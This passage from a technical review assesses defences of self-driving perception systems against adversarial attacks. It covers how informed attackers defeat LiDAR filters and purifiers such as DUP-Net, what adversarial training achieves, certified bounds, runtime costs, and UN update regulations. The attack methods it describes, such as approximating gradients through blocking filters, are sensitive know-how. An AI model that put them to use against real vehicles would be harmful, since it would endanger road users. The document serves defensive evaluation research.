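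With adversarial training, the average error for cars 60 to 80 metres away was −43 metres under weak random noise, but stayed below 1.5 metres under all three stronger attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training favoured nearby cars at the expense of distant ones, but that does not explain why only the weakest disturbance caused such a large error. Positive and negative errors can also cancel in all the averages, so the averages may understate the typical error.

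In the stop-sign tests, the effect of adversarial training depended heavily on the attack used for training. FGSM, which adds faint noise to the image, reduced the undefended detector's mAP to 72.7. Training on Auto-PGD raised this score to 85.6, but training on RP2, an attack that imitates stickers on the sign, lowered it to 40.8.

Chen and colleagues also tried contrastive learning, the method in their study closest to a feature-level defence. It trains the backbone to compute similar features for two altered versions of the same image. Under FGSM attacks, mAP rose only to between 75.7 and 79.7.

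The study's stop-sign results under Auto-PGD are of little use for judging the defences. The undefended detector still scored 95.1 under this attack, compared with 70.5 under random noise, so the attack cannot have been working properly. The study also describes no attack that was adapted to a defence.

### How a blocked gradient makes a defence look strong

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If a filter $g$ stands in front of the detector $f$, the chain rule gives

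$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(f(z))\Big|_{z=g(x)} ,$$

where $J_g$ measures how the filter's output responds to tiny changes in its input. With the filter described earlier that reduces 256 brightness levels to 32, changing a pixel from 99 to 100 has no effect on the output. $J_g$ is therefore zero, the whole gradient is zero, and PGD makes no progress. The defended system scores well, yet a larger or better-chosen change may still defeat it.

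Evaluators get round this by running the real filter in the forward pass and using a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. The simplest approximation treats the filter as returning its input unchanged, which is roughly true of any filter that barely alters clean data. If the filter is random, they average the gradient over many draws and look for a change to the input that works on most of them. In *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021) review this research on image classifiers and report that such approximations broke most preprocessing defences, while random transformations worked only against attackers who lacked full knowledge of the system.

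A blocked gradient often leaves signs in attack results. A single large step may do more damage than many small ones, or an attack computed on a different model may work better than one computed on the model itself. Some LiDAR detectors show the second sign even without a defence, because sorting points into voxels interferes with the gradient. In tests by Zhang, Hou and Yuan, the voxel detector Part-A² kept 75.1% of its clean mAP under PGD computed on the detector itself, but only 47.4% under PGD computed on a segmentation network, which does not detect boxes. Testing only with the detector's own gradients would make it seem much safer than it is.

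Researchers give two reasons for assuming that a real attacker would know the defence. Zhang, Hou and Yuan appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a secret key is public. Cao and colleagues give a more practical reason, which is that an attacker can buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its perception software, as researchers have done with Tesla's Autopilot. Anything learned that way applies to every car with the same software.

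### LiDAR filters once the attacker knows them

Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested the same transformations on eight LiDAR detectors twice. In the first test, PGD shifted points by up to 10 cm and the transformation came afterwards. In the second, the attacker computed the shifts on the transformed cloud. The table gives the percentage of clean mAP that remained. (The averages for the informed attacker come from the eight separate results in the paper.)

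| Transformation | PointPillars, uninformed | PointPillars, informed | Average of eight, uninformed | Average of eight, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 7.3 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Rotation by 22.5° | 59.5 | 7.7 | 59.9 | 47.8 |
| Mirror image | 41.7 | 8.6 | 57.4 | 47.1 |
| Enlargement by 2.5% | 52.1 | 7.7 | 54.1 | 47.5 |
| Random sampling of 95% | 9.5 | 7.5 | 51.7 | 47.5 |
| Outlier removal | 9.4 | 7.1 | 47.8 | 44.2 |

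Rotation was the best defence on average against the uninformed attacker, and for PointPillars it restored more than half of the clean score. The benefit disappeared against the informed attacker, and outlier removal left the detectors slightly worse off than no defence. The attacker could defeat rotation without approximating any gradients, simply by turning the point cloud by the same fixed angle first.

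Attacking learned filters takes more care, and the best-known test of them was done on single objects. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) concluded that simple defences worked against white-box attacks and that point-cloud classifiers were easier to defend than image classifiers. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, then attacked two leading defences with full knowledge of how they worked.

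DUP-Net, one of the defences tested, removes outliers and then adds points with an upsampling network. Its accuracy depended almost entirely on how much of the system the attacker included when calculating the attack.

| Attack computed on | Accuracy with DUP-Net |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3% |
| The classifier only | 84.5% |
| The classifier and the upsampling network | 74.7% |
| The complete system | 0.0% |

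The defence looks nearly perfect against the first attack, which was used in DUP-Net's original tests. The outlier filter either keeps a point or drops it, and this blocks the gradient. Sun and colleagues treated that choice as fixed during each step, which let the gradient pass through the remaining points. The successful attack changed the point clouds about twice as much as the original one, but people could still hardly see the difference.

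Switching to plain PGD was enough to reduce DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%, with shifts of no more than 0.5% of the object's full coordinate range. DUP-Net's good average in *APC*'s comparison therefore applies only to the attacks tested there, and the other purifiers in that comparison may have similar weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

The other defence, GvG-PointNet++, checks features inside the network. It estimates the object's centre from each small group of points and discards the features of any group whose estimate is too far off. The original tests attacked only the final classification. Sun and colleagues found that attacking only the centre estimates was more effective, because the network then discarded so many features that it could no longer recognise the object. With points shifted by up to 2.5% of the coordinate range, accuracy was 5.4% under the original attack and zero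 under the new one.

An attacker might target the learned gates of the Post Fusion Stabilizer and RESBev, two feature-level defences for cars, in the same way.

### What survived the informed attacks

Adversarial training was the most robust defence in the study by Sun and colleagues, but it still left models vulnerable. It adds no separate filter that an attacker could omit when computing gradients, so the attacker computes them through the retrained model. An ordinary PointNet trained with seven-step PGD classified only 16.1% of objects correctly under a 200-step PGD attack.

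Part of the problem was that PointNet keeps only the largest value of each feature over about a thousand points (max pooling), so each feature passes a training gradient back to only one point. Sun and colleagues replaced this with DeepSym, which sorts the values and feeds them all through a small network. Accuracy under attack rose to 33.6%, and clean accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.7%. With 20 PGD steps in training instead of seven, DeepSym reached 47.0%, compared with 18.5% for max pooling.

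The same experiments show that testing with a weak attack can reverse the ranking of defences. A version of PointNet that used the median value of each feature scored 77.6% under single-step FGSM, compared with 61.4% for DeepSym. Under a 200-step iterative attack, the median version fell to 14.5% and DeepSym to 55.4%, which shows that the median had slowed the attack without making the model robust.

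These were small classifiers, and even the best of them misclassified more than half of the attacked objects. The result supports adversarial training as the most dependable defence tested, at least against attacks of the kind and size used in training.

### Which defences have faced an informed attacker

Few defences in any family have been through such a test. The table includes the main ones described so far.

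| Family | Defence | Attack that allowed for the defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input preprocessing | Rotation, sampling and other simple transformations | PGD on the transformed cloud, eight LiDAR detectors | No useful protection |
| Input preprocessing | DUP-Net | Attack through the whole system, single objects | 0% accuracy |
| Adversarial training | PointNet with DeepSym | 200-step PGD on the trained model, single objects | 47% accuracy |
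| Adversarial detection | CARLO | False points moved or turned as a group | Attack failed |
| Adversarial detection | CARLO and Shadow-Catcher | Frustum attack on whole scenes | Most attacks still worked |
| Adversarial detection | LOP | PGD on PointPillars and LOP together | Success rate cut from 45% to 13% |
| Feature-level defence | Denoising blocks | 2,000-step PGD through the blocks, image classifier | 3.4 points better than adversarial training alone |
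| Feature-level defence | GvG-PointNet++ | PGD aimed at the feature check, single objects | 0% accuracy at moderate strength |

LOP did well against informed attackers, but its test covered only false cars close ahead. Neither feature-level test in the table involved a 3D detector. The APC, RESBev and DPP papers report no tests against informed attackers. Parsons and Li cite research in which an attacker shaped a cluster of points to pass both preprocessing filters and anomaly detectors while keeping its effect, so there is little reason to assume that an untested filter would stop such an attack.

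Adversarial training also gets an easy test when the attacks were prepared on the model before that training, as in the work of Li and colleagues and the BEVCA paper. The training changes the model's parameters, so these attacks are no longer truly white-box.

### Changing the detector while driving

An adaptive attacker needs a fixed target to practise on. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*, present Hyper3Def, which is designed to remove that target. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of other networks, generates several new vehicle detectors on demand, and the system combines their results. In tests on public data and in real-world experiments with an embedded computer, Hyper3Def resisted adaptive attacks better than adversarial training and other defences did.

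The newly generated parameters act as the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle. How well this works depends on how much the detectors differ, because attacks often transfer between models. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan attacked the detector 3DSSD with its own gradients, it kept 19.1% of its clean mAP. It kept 55.5% when the attack was computed on PointRCNN, which has a different design. Hiding the model helped a great deal here, but the transferred attack still did substantial damage. MSF-ADV transferred between fusion systems with a success rate of about 75%.

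Detectors from the same hypernetwork are probably more alike than 3DSSD and PointRCNN are. An attacker who obtained the hypernetwork could generate many detectors and search for one object that fools most of them, just as evaluators average over random transformations. Withstanding that attacker would be much stronger evidence for the defence than withstanding one who knows only earlier detectors.

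### Guarantees and their limits

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, even an adaptive one, can change the model's output. Their value therefore depends on how large the limit is and what it measures.

Certified defences for images have covered only very small digital changes, and Cao and colleagues decided in 2021 not to test them against MSF-ADV for this reason. One such limit was a total change of 0.5 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) on the ImageNet image collection. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, turning one colour value of one pixel from fully off to fully on is a change of 1. A poster or camouflage pattern changes an image by far more than the limit of 0.5.

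Researchers have also developed robustness guarantees for point clouds. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) cites PointGuard, a provably robust classification method. Sun and colleagues mention a certified method whose only limit is on the number of points the attacker modifies.

Voting is one way to prove a guarantee of this kind. The system draws many random samples of $k$ points from a cloud of $n$, classifies each sample separately and returns the most common answer. If an attacker moves $r$ points, the share of possible samples that contain none of them is

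$$q = \binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

Only the votes from the other samples can change. If the correct class had a share $p$ of the votes before the attack, it still has at least $p - (1-q)$ afterwards, and it is certain to win if that is more than half.

Take 1,024 points, samples of 16 and a correct class with 90% of the votes. If the attacker moves 20 points, $q$ is 0.73, so the correct class keeps at least 63% and the answer is safe, however far the points move. If the attacker moves 40, the bound falls to 43% and the guarantee is gone. (A real system can draw only a limited number of samples, so it has to estimate $p$ and its guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.)

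Sun and colleagues consider certified methods unhelpful in practice because they provide only a lower bound on robustness. A safety engineer would want such a bound if it covered realistic attacks, but a bound of 20 points is very small for a road. A spoofing laser can inject thousands of points into an older LiDAR, and a board beside a car can change hundreds.

Sampling is also hard to extend from single objects to street scenes. If a pedestrian accounts for ten points in a scan of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 would keep only one of them on average, and no detector could recognise a person from one point.

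## Running cost and the meaning of "no retraining"

A defence that withstands an informed attacker still has to run on the car's computer and pass the maker's safety checks. Developers of feature-level defences often call their modules "lightweight" and stress that the main network needs no retraining, but those claims cover only part of the work of deploying a defence.

### What a defence costs, and when

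| Cost | When the maker pays it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | For each version of the model | 100 epochs for RESBev |
| Attacked training data | For each version, or again in every epoch | Gradients through the whole model for every PGD step |
| Time per frame | On every frame in every car | About 46 ms for RESBev on BEVFormer |
| Memory | In every car | 1.4 GB for RESBev on BEVFormer |
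| Clean accuracy | On every drive | PointPillars' fall from 67.2 to 64.7 mAP after adversarial training |
| Engineering | When installing the defence | Fitting a module to the model's feature map, setting thresholds |
| Safety validation | At every release | Repeated simulator, track and road tests |

A manufacturer can spread the cost of training across a large fleet, but a defence that runs while driving takes up time and memory in every car. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as long as ordinary training but adds no computation while the car drives. A plug-in module may save some of that training, but it uses part of the car's computer whenever the car drives. If the manufacturer has to fit a faster computer to run the module, retraining could easily be cheaper.

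### Delay and distance

A LiDAR that turns 10 times a second leaves 100 ms to process each scan. In nuScenes, the LiDAR leaves 50 ms and the cameras, at 12 images a second, leave 83 ms. A detector that takes longer has to skip frames. At 50 km/h, the car also travels 14 cm for every 10 ms of delay.

Zhuo and colleagues measured what RESBev adds to BEVFormer.

| | BEVFormer | With RESBev | Change |
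|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 2.7 | 2.4 | −11% |
| Parameters | 69.1 million | 83.8 million | +21% |
| Operations per frame | 1,311 billion | 1,552 billion | +18% |
| Memory while driving | 8.4 GB | 9.8 GB | +17% |
| Memory during training | 28.5 GB | 32.1 GB | +13% |

The extra time per frame is

$$\frac{1}{2.4} - \frac{1}{2.7} = 0.4167 - 0.3704 = 0.046 \text{ seconds},$$

in which the car travels 64 cm. (Both frame rates are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 31 to 62 ms.)

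Most of the delay comes from BEVFormer itself, which needs 370 ms per frame even without a defence and so can use fewer than one in four of the camera images. If it processes one frame at a time, a pedestrian who appears just after it starts on a frame will not be included until the next one. The car may then travel for the time it takes to process two frames before it detects the pedestrian, which is 10.3 metres without RESBev and 11.6 metres with it.

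Some of RESBev's delay may be avoidable. Its predictor needs only the previous map and the car's motion, so it could run while the backbone processes the current images. Only the second stage, which merges the prediction with the current map, has to run after the backbone finishes. This overlap would reduce the delay only if the computer had spare capacity.

The extra memory mostly holds intermediate results. At two bytes each, the 14.7 million added parameters take up about 29 MB of the 1.4 GB.

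The reported increase of 241 billion operations is harder to explain. If the cross-attention compares every cell of one map with every cell of the other, with 40,000 cells per map and 256 numbers per cell, it needs about 819 billion multiplications, more than three times the reported increase. Perhaps each cell attends only to part of the map, or the counting software did not count the attention operations. In either case, the measured time is the more reliable figure.

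### From a data-centre card to a car

Zhuo and colleagues averaged the time over 500 frames, after 100 warm-up frames. An average does not show the slowest frames, which a planner also has to allow for. The team trained on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and probably did the timing on one too, since *BEVDiffuser* reports the same 2.7 frames a second for BEVFormer on an A100.

Software can affect speed more than the graphics card does. *BEVDiffuser* gives 2.9 frames a second for BEVFusion on the A100, while Dong and colleagues got 14.1 on an RTX 4080 Super, a desktop card, from a model with the same number of parameters. A difference that large in favour of the desktop card must come mainly from how the two groups implemented or measured the model.

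This also makes percentages misleading. The Post Fusion Stabilizer (PFS) of Dong and colleagues raised BEVFusion's time per frame from 70.9 to 76.6 ms, or 8%. The same 5.7 ms would add less than 2% to the slower version of BEVFusion. RESBev's 46 ms is small relative to BEVFormer's 370 ms, but it would add 65% to a detector that takes 71 ms. Zhuo and colleagues tested RESBev's accuracy on BEVFusion but published no timing for that pairing.

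A module's own running time can also depend on the model it protects. PFS took 19 ms on UniBEV, another fusion detector, more than three times as long as on BEVFusion. With PFS, BEVFusion still finishes within the 100 ms between scans on Dong and colleagues' test vehicle, at least on a desktop card. UniBEV takes 436 ms with PFS and 417 ms without it, so it is too slow either way.

None of the feature-level defences for a single car has a published time per frame on a vehicle computer. Wu calls BFDM a real-time defence, but the abstract gives no timings, and Wu discusses real-time operation again in the thesis's chapter on future work.

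The closest evidence comes from the two LiDAR methods that uncover hidden vehicles. On a Jetson Orin, DPP's filter took 4.6 times as long as on a desktop processor, and the surface-estimation method took about twice as long as on a workstation. Similar slowdowns would increase RESBev's 46 ms on an A100 to roughly 90 to 210 ms. This is a rough guess, because an A100 is not a workstation and a manufacturer would normally compress a network before putting it in a car. Compression might also change the small corrections a feature module makes, so the manufacturer would have to test the defence again.

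### Four meanings of "no retraining"

| What the developer trains | Examples | Extra work on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | JPEG compression, outlier removal, CARLO, Shadow-Catcher | Yes |
| A separate purifier | LiDARPure, DU-AP, APC | Yes |
| A module inside a frozen model | PFS; BFDM, according to Wu; possibly RESBev | Yes |
| The model itself, with help that is later removed | BEVDiffuser | No |

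Even methods with nothing to train need adjusting. Shadow-Catcher's recommended limit, for example, did not suit a real detector's boxes. Someone has to choose such limits for each detector and sensor, using data not included in the final tests.

Building a separate purifier may not require access to the detector's parameters, so this is the most practical option for a company that buys its detector from a supplier.

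PFS is the clearest example of a module inside a frozen model. Dong and colleagues trained only the module's 3.3 million parameters, in three stages totalling 14 epochs. About half the training frames were clean, and the rest had simulated sensor faults, which take little computation to generate. To train PFS against attacks, they would also have to compute gradients through the detector.

RESBev may not belong in this group. Zhuo and colleagues say that it works without modifying the backbone, but they may mean only the backbone's design, since they never state that its parameters stay fixed. Two details suggest, though not conclusively, that training may have changed the parameters. Their formula blocks gradients through the clean feature map that serves as the target, which would be unnecessary if the backbone were frozen. Training BEVFormer with RESBev also took more memory than training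 BEVFormer alone, whereas training a small module behind a frozen backbone should take less, because the computer does not have to store the backbone's intermediate results.

Training RESBev is also a lot of work. Two of its five training corruptions are attacks: FGSM, which takes one gradient step, and PGD, which takes 5, 10 or 15. Suppose that training uses all five corruptions and all three strengths equally often, and computes each attack afresh. The current frames then need an average of

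$$\frac{1 + 10}{5} = 2.2$$

forward and backward passes through the model just to generate attacks. Over 100 epochs that makes 220 passes per training frame, as many as 20 epochs of adversarial training with ten-step PGD. Attacks on the previous frames would add more. Computing each attack once and reusing it would cost far less, but the paper does not specify which method Zhuo and colleagues used.

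BEVDiffuser adds no computation when the model runs, but it requires the most training, first of a diffusion network and then of a new copy of the model from scratch. The BEVDiffuser paper calls the method "plug-and-play". This means only that the final model has the same architecture as the original, and every parameter may be different.

### When the model changes

Manufacturers update their perception models to fix errors and add new data. A module trained on the old model's features may then stop working, because an update can change what each channel of a feature map represents. Real updates change the features in complex ways, but suppose one only swaps two channels and adjusts the detection head to match. The detector still produces the same boxes, but a module between the backbone and the head now receives the wrong values in both channels.

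RESBev's training target is the clean feature map from the model's own backbone, so changing the backbone changes the target. It is safest to assume that the maker has to retrain the module after every backbone update. Dong et al. and Zhuo et al. tested their modules on several models, but neither group tested whether a trained module still works after an update without further training.

There is some evidence that part of the training can carry over from one model to another. BEVDiffuser trained a diffusion network on the smallest BEVFormer and reused it for BEVFormer-base and BEVFormerV2, training only the layers that resize the maps. But all three models belong to the same family, and BEVDiffuser trained a separate diffusion network for BEVFusion.

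Input preprocessing depends less on the model, because a point cloud has the same format whichever network receives it. It depends more on the sensor, as DU-AP's weaker results with a 16-beam LiDAR suggest. A manufacturer that updates its software monthly but keeps the same LiDAR for years would therefore retrain a purifier less often than a feature module.

### What a plug-in saves in validation

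Dong and colleagues argue that changing a detector's architecture is costly because the maker must revalidate and recalibrate the system. A plug-in avoids part of that work. If the backbone stays frozen, earlier tests of its feature maps remain valid, and engineers can switch the module off to recover the old detector exactly.

Tests of the final boxes are different because every box now depends on a feature map that the module may have altered. The tracker and planner receive different positions and confidences even when nobody is attacking. Dong and colleagues describe the almost neutral starting state of PFS as a measure for safe deployment, but that neutrality holds only before training, so the maker has to measure what the trained module does.

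Average scores are not enough for this purpose. PFS raised BEVFusion's clean mAP by 0.3 points, but detection of pedestrians or of objects close to the car could still have worsened. *BEVDiffuser* at least reports each class separately. For BEVFormer-base, the pedestrian score rose from 49.4 to 50.3, while the car score barely changed, at 61.8 compared with 61.9.

RESBev also requires more testing because it feeds each rebuilt map into the next prediction. A detector that used to treat every frame separately would now depend on earlier frames, so single-frame tests would no longer cover its behaviour. Engineers would have to replay whole drives, including some that begin with a bad frame.

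### What the rules require

United Nations vehicle-approval Regulations 155, on cybersecurity, and 156, on software updates, are relevant to such changes. In the European Union, Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. An amending act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, adds Regulation 156 to the requirements for approving whole vehicles.

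*Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish version of UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) Regulation 156 in the EU's Official Journal, defines software as digital data and instructions in an electronic control system. New network parameters are digital data, and the regulation makes no exception for a frozen backbone, so installing new parameters in approved cars appears to count as a software update whether they belong to a backbone or to an added module.

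For each update, the maker must have a way to determine:

- which other systems depend on the changed one;
- whether the update affects any approved system;
- whether it adds or alters functions, and whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle;
- whether it affects anything else that the vehicle needs to operate safely.

The maker must also record that the update has passed verification and validation. For a plug-in, it is harder to decide whether earlier test results still apply. Tests of the backbone alone may still count, but earlier tests of the complete detector were run without the plug-in and so do not cover the updated system.

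The vehicle maker may also have to report a change to the approval authority. Section 8 of *UN Regulation No. 156*, in Glama's English copy, requires this when the change affects the vehicle's technical performance or the required documents. The authority can then accept the change or ask for another test report. That section concerns approval of the update process, and driving functions have their own rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, has sections on system validation, software identification and changes to an approved vehicle.

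Regulation 156 does not specify a test for neural networks or set a minimum score, with or without an attack. It requires suitable verification methods, which the manufacturer must choose and justify. Regulation 155 also works through audits, in which the Vehicle Certification Agency assesses the manufacturer's management system and interviews the people responsible for it. Whether a manufacturer seriously tests against a patterned poster or a spoofing laser therefore depends largely on its own risk analysis.

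A vehicle maker keeps this responsibility even when it buys the module from a supplier, because only vehicle makers can obtain approval under Regulation 155. They have to show that they manage the risks from their suppliers, for instance through contracts. A supplier that promises "no retraining" would still have to provide evidence of how the module behaves in that maker's car.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, deals with neural networks more directly but is voluntary. A manufacturer that follows it builds a reasoned case that the AI component is safe enough. Adding a module that alters every feature map would be a good reason to reopen that case.

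Regulations may tie tests more closely to software versions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to amend 13 regulations, including 155, 156 and 171, by adding rules on software identification and updates. Makers would have to tell the testing services which hardware and software influence a system's performance. The plan would also avoid repeating tests where possible, which could help a maker that can show exactly which results a new module leaves unchanged.
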